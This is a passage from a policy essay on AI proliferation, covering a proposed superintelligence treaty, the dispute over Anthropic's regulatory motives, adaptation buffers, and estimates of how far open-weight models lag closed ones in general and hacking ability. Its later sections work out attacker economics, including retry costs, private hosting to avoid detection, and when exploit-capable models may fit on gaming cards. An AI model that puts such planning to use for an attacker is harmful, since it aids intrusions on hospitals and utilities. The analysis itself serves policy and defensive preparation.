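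The treaty would have major drawbacks. The coalition would track researchers and could impose sanctions, and as a last resort its members could attack a facility that was building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, but they think the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the treaty. I think that follows if the estimate is roughly right and the treaty would remove much of the risk. For someone who mainly fears crime with downloaded models, though, the treaty is a drastic measure designed for a different problem. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist.

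### The charge of self-interest

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture here means getting the government to write rules that keep out competitors. In March 2026 he said that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" for chips and models, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). By August he was calling the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers and are known for long queues. He argued that models would wait for approval while China carried on without the same constraints.

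Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt criticized Anthropic on different grounds in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), whose full headline continues, "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good." He regards distillation as a form of learning from someone else's work, much as Anthropic learned from books, some of them pirated copies for which it later paid authors a large settlement. He thinks treating distillation as theft would damage American AI. Advocates of open models told Axios that rules against distillation could also restrict models that developers had built independently.

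Masnick is right that Anthropic is badly placed to complain about copying. But Amodei's main argument is that distillation weakens chip controls, which could be true even if distillation were fair. Both men think distilled models stay behind the leading ones, but only Amodei thinks it matters a great deal whether China is a few months behind or much further.

In August the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei answered in a post on X, and Sacks made his DMV remark in response. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. Kahn sides with Amodei on regulation, noting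 that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though each has to follow food safety rules.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic accepts burdens on itself. In Massachusetts it endorsed a bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. This evidence is not conclusive, because a company with billions in revenue can afford tests that would ruin a smaller rival.

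Self-interest is a poor explanation for the whole position. Seger and colleagues mostly worked at universities and policy institutes, and they made their case in 2023, well before the quarrel over Kimi K3. MIRI's treaty would stop Anthropic from training its next model. Self-interest is a more plausible motive for supporting vetted access, because the companies sell the access they ration.

Sacks has a stronger argument than the one about motives. He wrote that Amodei believes advanced AI is too powerful to distribute, whereas Sacks and his allies believe "it is too powerful to centralize". This is Howard's worry about concentrated power, and it would still matter if everyone at Anthropic had good motives. Amodei rightly argued in his August post that open weights only partly solve the problem, because people still need chips to run them, but open weights would still help people who don't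 want to depend on Anthropic.

### When a test amounts to a ban

A small developer may be unable to pay for months of testing, or to stay in business while it waits for the result. The exemptions Amodei describes would spare most start-ups and universities, but they work less well for a small group that builds a highly capable model cheaply, for instance by distillation. An exemption based on money would let that group publish a dangerous model without a test, while one based on capability would require it to pass the same test as Google with a tiny fraction of the staff. A government could remove much of this burden by paying for the tests and promising an answer within a fixed time.

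Open-weight developers of any size face a harder problem. A closed model can pass the test with its filters and monitoring on, because its users can't switch them off. Seger and colleagues want the test of an open model to consider what it could do after people modify it, which is the right test for predicting harm. But two models with identical abilities can then get different results, so that the closed one can be sold while the open one stays unpublished. A rule with the same wording for open and closed models could therefore ban the most capable open models in practice, unless their developers find safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

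## The case for preparing for spread instead of preventing it

Restricting a release helps only until somebody else builds a model that can do the same things. Some researchers expect this to happen even if a particular model is restricted, so they would put most of the effort into strengthening society's defences. They still consider the danger serious. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that AI could make it much easier to hack a power grid or release a new pathogen, and that a single attack could kill thousands or even millions of people. But she doesn't think this means governments must keep capable models out of most people's hands indefinitely.

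### How falling costs spread a capability

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a simple model of why capabilities spread. A developer spends *i* dollars on computing. Hardware turns the money into *b* operations, and training methods turn the operations into a model with performance *p*:

*b* = *f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*) and *p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*b*), so *p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*))

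Training an AI model to a given level of performance gets cheaper as hardware and methods improve. Between 2006 and 2021, the number of operations a dollar could buy on AI hardware doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better methods meant that the computing needed to train a model to recognise images with a given accuracy halved every nine months. Together, those rates halve the cost of training about every six and a half months, which roughly fits the prices that Pilz and colleagues report. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

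Rising efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the largest spenders reach new capabilities first. The table shows both effects, cautiously assuming that the cost halves only once a year.

| Years from now | Cost of a model that costs $100 million today | What $100 million of training would have cost at today's efficiency |
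|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 3 | $12.5 million | $800 million |
| 5 | about $3.1 million | $3.2 billion |
| 10 | about $98,000 | about $102 billion |

After ten years, the old model costs about as much as renting eight H100s for six months at the October 2026 price. The cost could fall this far sooner. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a Center for a New American Security estimate that the cost falls about a thousandfold in five years.

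The big company still has a lead, though, because by the time a small group can train a model with some dangerous capability, the company has moved on to models that nobody else can afford. Pilz and colleagues think it could use these to protect everyone else, for instance by finding security flaws before anyone can exploit them with weaker models. This works less well if performance reaches a ceiling, as it did long ago for reading handwritten digits. Small groups then catch up, and the company's only remaining advantage is that it can run more copies.

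The basic model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that people can use only AI models they have trained themselves. In practice, the largest companies have raised their budgets and kept their best methods secret, which lengthens their lead. But other people can avoid training a model by downloading or stealing a finished one. Falling costs matter because they would eventually end a company's monopoly on a capability even if nobody published or stole the model's weights.

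Toner argues that a government can watch the most advanced models by concentrating on the few companies with enormous clusters, but that to stop anyone from getting help with smallpox, it has to restrict a fixed level of capability, which takes less computing every year. She compares the second task to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little. Chip export controls might reduce the number of countries or companies that can build a leading model, but they won't stop somebody from running eight accelerators in a basement.

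### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For cyberattacks, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models into widely used security software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, better disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment, and vaccines or drugs that work against many pathogens. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these as a sketch.

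Developers can allow more time to prepare by delaying the release of equivalent open models, and researchers can do so by forecasting a capability before it fully arrives. Companies already run trials that measure how much a model helps people with tasks relevant to making biological weapons, and a worrying result is a reason to start preparing at once. Toner thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun when OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving such help.

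A defence is ready in time if putting it in place takes less time than the forecast and the buffer provide together. Toner wrote that a capability often took only a couple of years to get from a world-class cluster to a gaming chip, and several estimates from 2026 put open models well under a year behind closed ones. She doesn't promise that this is enough time, and she wouldn't like our chances if several new threats arrived at once, along with economic and political upheaval.

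### Defences outside the model

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Restrictions on models act on the first two stages, while adaptation acts on the other three.

A criminal might use AI to write convincing emails and steal an arms manufacturer's secrets. The company can make the attempt harder by hiding its employees' contact details. It can make the attempt less likely to succeed by training its staff and limiting who can open sensitive files. It can reduce the damage from a successful theft by planting false documents among the real ones. These measures work whether the criminal uses a closed model, an open one or no AI at all.

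The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for such defences in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a model often lacks the information to determine whether a request is harmful. Someone who asks for a persuasive email might use it to advertise a product or to steal a password, and only the sender knows which. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the attack without relying on the model to detect the sender's intent.

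Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to aim for resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm. They recommend early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, all of which would be useful even if their view of AI is wrong. They also recommend promoting competition through open models, but concede that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They object to restriction because it relies on a single barrier. If a model leaks or training suddenly gets cheaper, a country that has neglected its other defences will have little protection.

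Computer security offers a good precedent for preparing for the spread of AI. Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks it, have for years found flaws on a scale no person could match. They are free to download, and defenders have used them to make software safer. But there was also a period when teenagers could knock major websites offline. Kapoor and Narayanan accept in a second essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

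### How far the preparations had got in 2026

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was an early test of whether defenders could use a buffer well, and the results so far are mixed.

Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* concludes that Mythos and the models that followed it have made finding software flaws much faster, but not fixing them. A company has to write a repair, check that it doesn't break anything and get customers to install it, and companies were already struggling to keep up with the number of reports. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that the Trump administration meanwhile proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps American organisations defend their networks.

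Early access for defenders is further along, through the vetted programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI run. An executive order of 2 June also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate federal screening of selected models for up to 30 days before release. But Mythos went first mostly to large companies with good security teams. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency spent weeks asking Anthropic for access.

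The head start may also have been shorter than Anthropic hoped. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which opposes restrictions on open models, reports that two security firms achieved comparable results within weeks using older open-weight models. This suggests that skilled people can get more out of an old model once they know what to look for. It doesn't show that the older models were as good as Mythos, because matching a published discovery is easier than making it.

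DNA synthesis screening has made less visible progress. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included rules to encourage screening, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan still listed better screening among the things governments needed to do. Its obvious weakness is that an attacker will look for a supplier that doesn't check.

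Incident reporting is weak too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, takes its cases from news reports, so it misses whatever journalists don't cover. They want rules requiring organisations to report harmful events. In 2026 they had still seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support. For downloaded models, reports would have to come mainly from victims such as banks and hospitals.

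Kapoor and Narayanan plausibly argue that progress has been slow because resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with one order. This is also a problem for their own position. They reject restriction partly because governments couldn't enforce it for long, but their alternative needs governments to do many ordinary things well, and by their own account the American government is bad at that.

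### Which harms leave time to adapt

Society can realistically adapt within months when a few organisations can protect many people at once. A browser maker can send a security fix to millions of computers, an email provider can improve its filters for every customer, and banks can add checks on unusual payments. Fraud and common hacking will continue, but society can absorb some failures while it improves its defences.

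Hospitals and power companies often can't move that fast, because they run old equipment that is hard to switch off or replace. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a British government assessment that AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks is doubling every four months. If that continued, it would double three times in the year a hospital might take to replace a vulnerable system. A plan to switch to manual operation or restore the system from backups may be more useful in the meantime.

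Pandemics are the hardest case, as Amodei argues, because a buffer of several months is too short for a new vaccine. It is long enough to buy masks or tighten checks on DNA orders, if governments already have the money and legal powers. Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and that governments can restrict some of these. Much of the preparation would be worth doing for natural pandemics alone, so governments needn't wait for a dangerous model before starting. Still, one failure could kill a very large number of people, and there might be no chance to learn from it.

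Adaptation also does little for someone whose face appears in fake pornography. A court can punish the person who made it and a website can take it down, but only after the victim has been harmed.

*How Powerful AIs Get Cheap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, shows how much depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more. It starts from the same falling costs as Pilz and colleagues but reaches nearly the opposite policy. It mainly compares AI to cryptography, which the American government largely controlled until cheap computers put it within everyone's reach. Losing that control turned out well because encryption mostly protects people, but it would have been a disaster if the technology had mostly helped people break into things. The essay therefore recommends using the buffer to build a lasting system of restrictions, perhaps led by the United States and China. Pilz and colleagues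 also allow for restrictions if a capability strongly favours attackers, though they doubt that anyone could fully control its spread.

### A buffer needs someone to hold back

Like Zuckerberg's argument about defenders, the case for preparation relies on a head start, which exists only if developers hold back the newest model for a while. Preparing for spread therefore depends partly on the restraint that supporters of prevention want to require.

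Most advocates of preparation accept that delaying or restricting access may help. Toner supports limited delays and thinks it is valuable that the most advanced models have stayed private while open equivalents followed months or years later. Pilz and colleagues warn developers against publishing the weights of advanced models. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and the Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

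So far the buffer has come mostly from commercial self-interest, because companies that sell access to their best models have a reason not to give them away. That could change if an open-weight developer took the lead, or if a company decided that publishing its best model would hurt its rivals. People who want to rely on preparation would then have to choose between a compulsory delay and no delay. Forecasts would still give them some warning, but probably less than they need for biology.

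The remaining disagreement is largely about how long a delay should last and who should have the power to impose it. Toner objects to indefinite restriction because it would require increasing surveillance as costs fell. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments would move from delaying releases to licensing research, and ask supporters of restriction to say where they would stop. A delay with a fixed end date would partly address that worry, but the right length depends on the threat, since thirty days may be enough to repair a browser but is far too short to replace a power grid's control systems.

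## How soon advanced capability reaches cheap hardware

An adaptation buffer ends when attackers can run the new capability themselves, and how soon that happens depends on their hardware. The best open-weight models need a server with eight or more accelerators, which most people would have to rent. Models that fit on a gaming card are weaker and take longer to reach any given level, so if the best open models are four months behind the closed ones, models that run on home computers are further behind.

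### What fits on which machine

A model with 32 billion weights takes 64 GB of memory at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, which is too much for a 32 GB gaming card. Quantising the weights to 4 bits cuts that to 16 GB, so the model fits. A model with a trillion weights takes 500 GB even at 4 bits, which is too much for any gaming card but fits on a server with eight H100s.

In practice a model needs somewhat more memory. Quantisation software divides the weights into small blocks and rounds each weight to one of a few levels (4 bits allow sixteen). It also stores a scale for each block, for converting the levels back into numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, assumes 0.54 bytes per weight at 4 bits. It also allows about 2 GB for working space and about 7 GB for the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for the 8,000 tokens being processed. On those assumptions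 a 32 GB card can run a model of about 40 billion weights, and the previous generation's 24 GB card can run one of about 27 billion.

Models that reason before they answer can write 20,000 tokens, which increases the cache to about 16 GB. At that length, the 32-billion-weight model no longer fits in memory unless the user shrinks the cache too.

Running a model at 8 bits instead of 16 seems to cause almost no loss of quality. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran a leading Chinese open-weight model at 8 bits for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and reproduced the developer's scores on two public tests. Epoch AI warns that compressing a model to well below 4 bits usually damages it significantly.

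### Sparse models save arithmetic but not memory

Many large models are sparse, or "mixture-of-experts", models. Many of their layers contain a large number of small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. For example, Amazon Ergo, which Raschka (2026) ranks as the best American open-weight model in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, has 1.1 trillion weights but uses only 55 billion for each token. It therefore needs about a twentieth of the arithmetic of an ordinary model its size.

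A mixture-of-experts model must still keep all its experts in memory, because the router selects again for each token and any expert could be used next. At 4 bits per weight, Ergo takes 550 GB.

A user can keep the experts in a computer's main memory, which is cheaper but much slower. An RTX 5090 reads its own memory at about 1,800 GB a second, while a typical desktop reads its main memory at about 100 GB a second. Ergo has to read about 27.5 GB of weights per token. Even if such a desktop had enough memory, it would take at least four and a half minutes to produce a 1,000-token answer. That is too slow for conversation, but it might do for a job that can run for days.

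### The lag in general ability

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The best open-weight models lagged behind the leading models by an average of four months.

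"Not significantly better" is a generous test. Epoch resampled its benchmark data many times and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Raschka used a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and took the higher score at face value. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo was 177 days behind. Among older models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

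CAISI's assessment put GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. That is a lag of six months. CAISI used item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving it is

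*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. On CAISI's published scale, 400 more points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points above the task's difficulty solves it ten times out of eleven. The method lets CAISI compare models that took different tests, but it reduces each model to one number, which hides uneven strengths.

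### The lag in hacking

The most detailed estimate for hacking comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in July 2026. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. A data analyst could do the easiest, while the hardest would normally require someone with ten years of experience in computer security. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it.

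AISI also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI used these results to estimate a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. The upper estimate of seven months looks a little low, because another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse on the simulated attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

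Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 when the British and American institutes tested it jointly in July, but it was still far behind the best closed models. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. The leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Those models achieved the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

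On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. UK AISI / CAISI gave no lag in months, and Kimi K3's overall hacking score has a wide margin of error because it is based only on ExploitBench. Still, the result on The Last Ones is hard to reconcile with a general lag of 95 days. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have learned little about advanced hacking because Moonshot distilled it from a closed model that blocks such requests.

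Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* introduced a hacking version of the Epoch index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit building. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 had scored 160 on it by October 2026. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 162 in April, so Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at six to seven months. The best closed models had meanwhile reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

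Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) also examined GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, they concluded that it could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview had done five months before they wrote. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Z.ai's own figures also suggest that the two models have similar capabilities. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), and Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent when CAISI tested it. Z.ai and CAISI may have run the benchmark differently, so the scores may not be directly comparable.

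### Why the estimates disagree

| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best on each day | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule | Average over January to May 2026 |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | Release |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | 3 December 2026 |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months | Release |
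| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | Release |
| AISI | Hacking, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months | Release |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |

Some of the disagreement comes only from measuring the lag at different times. An open model's score doesn't improve after release, so its lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. GLM-5.3 was two months old when Epoch measured it. On its launch day in mid-August, the same comparison would have given a lag of about four or five months, well within AISI's range.

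The estimates conflict on whether open models lag further behind closed ones in hacking than in other abilities. Epoch's numbers suggest that they do, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the best closed models in hacking than in overall ability.

#### Public and private tests

Developers can tune their models to a public benchmark, but not to a test the evaluator keeps secret. A public benchmark's answers can also get into the training data by accident. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating programs into other programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Tuning or leaked answers may explain why the gap was smaller on the public test. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on the private test CAISI found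 it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

The two tests also measure different skills, so tuning may not explain the whole difference. But *How far behind are open models*, an essay on LessWrong, compared separate sets of public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. CAISI avoided this by downloading the weights and running them on its own cloud servers.

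#### Tests that are too easy or too narrow

GLM-5.2 scored 99 per cent on one of CAISI's mathematics tests and GPT-5.5 scored 100, but a test this easy for both models leaves almost no room for a difference to show. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue on similar grounds against using the same set of benchmarks for every year, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era of models.

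A single hard test can also mislead. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and reproduce software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8, so there was no lag by that measure. But SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) noted that GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks.

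#### Short tasks and long ones

Small differences in reliability at each step grow over a long task. On a task with 32 steps in a row, a model with a 98 per cent chance of success at each step finishes about half the time, while a model with a 93 per cent chance finishes only about one time in ten. A short test might barely separate the two. This example simplifies a real attack, where a model can also get stuck on a single step because it lacks the skill, and AISI couldn't tell whether unreliability or a missing skill had stopped GLM-5.2. AISI also gives its network results less weight because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

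Open models also seem to trail closed ones by a wide margin on ordinary work. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and building data tools. No model was reliably good enough, but Mantell and Stewart report that the closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding, while the open ones struggled even with those.

#### Models the public cannot use

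All these comparisons use the date a closed model's score became known, but companies may have had the ability earlier in models they kept private. Those extra months lengthen the buffer for most defenders only if the company shares what it has found with them.

Evaluators also rightly switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure what the models could do at their best. But a criminal can't switch off those safeguards and may get more help from a weaker model that doesn't refuse.

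The government tests are the best evidence on hacking ability, because the evaluators have no model to sell and use private tasks as well as public ones. Based on these tests and Epoch's index, four to seven months is a reasonable estimate of the best open-weight model's lag, though the lag on long unsupervised tasks is probably around seven months or longer. AISI warns that its results can't be extended to other abilities, so a short lag in hacking is little evidence of a short lag in biology.

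### What runs at home

The main estimate for a single gaming card is from August 2025. Epoch took the best open models small enough for the leading card of the time, fitted a straight line to their scores over the years, and measured how far it ran behind the same line for the best models of any kind. The lag depended on the measure:

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
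| MMLU-Pro, questions on many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, votes by users who compare two answers | 12.4 months |

The first three depend heavily on exam-style questions, which are the easiest kind to tune a small model for. Epoch AI says the real lag may be somewhat longer, and I'd guess the 12 months from user votes is more accurate for everyday use. Epoch also left out models too big for the card's own memory. Anyone willing to wait for slow answers could run one of these somewhat better models, which would shorten the lag modestly.

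The list in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* suggests that Epoch had not updated this estimate by the end of October 2026, but its general index allows a rough check. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a sparse model from February 2026 with 35 billion weights, would fit on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits. It scored 144.9. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 in April 2025, so the home-sized model was at least ten months behind. Qwen's score has a margin of error of about 4 points below and 6 above, and Epoch tested the version that Alibaba hosts, which may do better than a quantised copy at home.

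Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights, scored 148.2, only 3 points more than Qwen 3.5 Flash, which came out a month later. A home computer can therefore get close to a rented server on exams. The difference probably matters more in long tasks, where the small model makes more mistakes and has less memory for its work.

These home estimates don't cover hacking. If hacking followed the same pattern, models that run on a gaming card would be 6 to 12 months behind the trend of the best models. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend when Anthropic announced it in April 2026. Adding the two gives 13 to 19 months, so a model that matches it might run on a gaming card between May and November 2027. This projection is crude, but it roughly indicates how long a hospital or a water company has before a lone attacker could run such a model on a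 home computer.

### What it costs to run

Open models are also cheaper to use, though by how much varies enormously. AISI compared open and closed models of similar ability at the developers' advertised prices:

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run on a simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| The same | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
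| One short task that both models always solve | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| The same | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 cost about two-fifths as much as its closed counterpart, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about a forty-fifth as much as its own. The last two rows cover only tasks that both models solve every time, so they leave out harder tasks that only the closed model may be able to solve.

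Low prices partly make up for low reliability, because an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Ten runs of AISI's network simulation would cost $460 at GLM-5.2's price. On a real network, however, each failure might alert somebody, a risk the simulation leaves out because it has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

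These prices are also for a hosted service, where the host can see who is paying and perhaps what they are doing. Someone who wants privacy has to rent a whole server, at about $22 an hour for eight H100s. Running a model on a gaming card costs roughly ten cents an hour in electricity, and nobody else needs to know about it. A criminal therefore has to consider the trade-off between ability and secrecy, as well as the cost.

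### Whether the gap is closing

The published trends point in different directions. AISI found that the lag in hacking had shortened from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. Epoch found that the general lag had grown slightly, from an average of 3 months between January 2023 and October 2025 to 4 months in early 2026. Epoch's choice of rule changes its estimate by 2 months, which is more than this increase, so the increase is weak evidence that the lag is growing.

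A forecast from June 2026 shows how a single index can mislead. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on Artificial Analysis's main index and projected that the gap between open models and the frontier would close on that day. Dborin was sceptical of this result because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's measurement on a related index put the gap at 93 days.

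A better measurement would track particular achievements. An evaluator would record when a closed model first did something, such as finishing a given simulated attack in at least half its attempts, and when an open-weight model first did the same. The tests would have to be private and include long tasks, and the evaluator would have to run the weights itself and add harder tests as models improved. If the time between the two dates shortened with each successive achievement, the lag would be shrinking. It would also help to record the gap in ability on each date, because faster progress by the leading companies can widen that gap even if the lag in months stays the same.

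The evaluator should repeat this for each budget and set the budgets in dollars. Epoch's estimate for home computers assumed a card that cost under $2,500, but by mid-November 2026 the same card cost $6,599. Someone with $2,500 now has to buy a smaller card. The models that fit on a gaming card may well be catching up, while the models that people can run after being priced out of that card fall further behind.

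AISI and CAISI already have a suitable test for measuring how far open-weight models lag in serious hacking, called The Last Ones. By July 2026, the best closed models could finish it in six or seven out of ten attempts, while Kimi K3 finished it in one. Recording when an open-weight model matches the closed models on this test would measure the lag better than another average over public benchmarks.

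## What small groups can train, and how far chip controls reach

Anyone who runs an open-weight model at home depends on someone else having paid to train it. If companies stopped publishing these models, outsiders would have to train their own, and their access to chips would matter far more than it does now.

### Training from scratch

At about 6 FLOP per weight for each token, training a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. At the precision usual for training, an RTX 5090 can do about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP a second and an H100 about 10<sup>15</sup>. If the software achieves 40 per cent of those speeds, training takes this long:

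| Training run | FLOP | One gaming card | Eight H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights, 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 17 days | 10 hours | seconds |
| 10 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 24 years | 7 months | 25 minutes |
| A very large run | 10<sup>26</sup> | 40,000 years | 1,000 years | 29 days |

The gaming card would also run out of memory. The usual training method needs about 16 bytes per weight, because it stores the weight, the latest correction to it and running averages of earlier corrections. A model with 10 billion weights would therefore need 160 GB. A 32 GB card can fully train a model with at most about 2 billion weights, unless it keeps moving data to and from slower memory.

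Seven months on the server would cost about $115,000 in rent, which many small companies could afford. Training INTELLECT-1, a 2024 model, took exactly this much computing. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on Epoch's general index. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which is free to download and small enough to run on a gaming card, scored 144.9. A group starting today would have better data and methods, but it would probably still struggle to match models it could download for free.

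### Small teams with borrowed clusters

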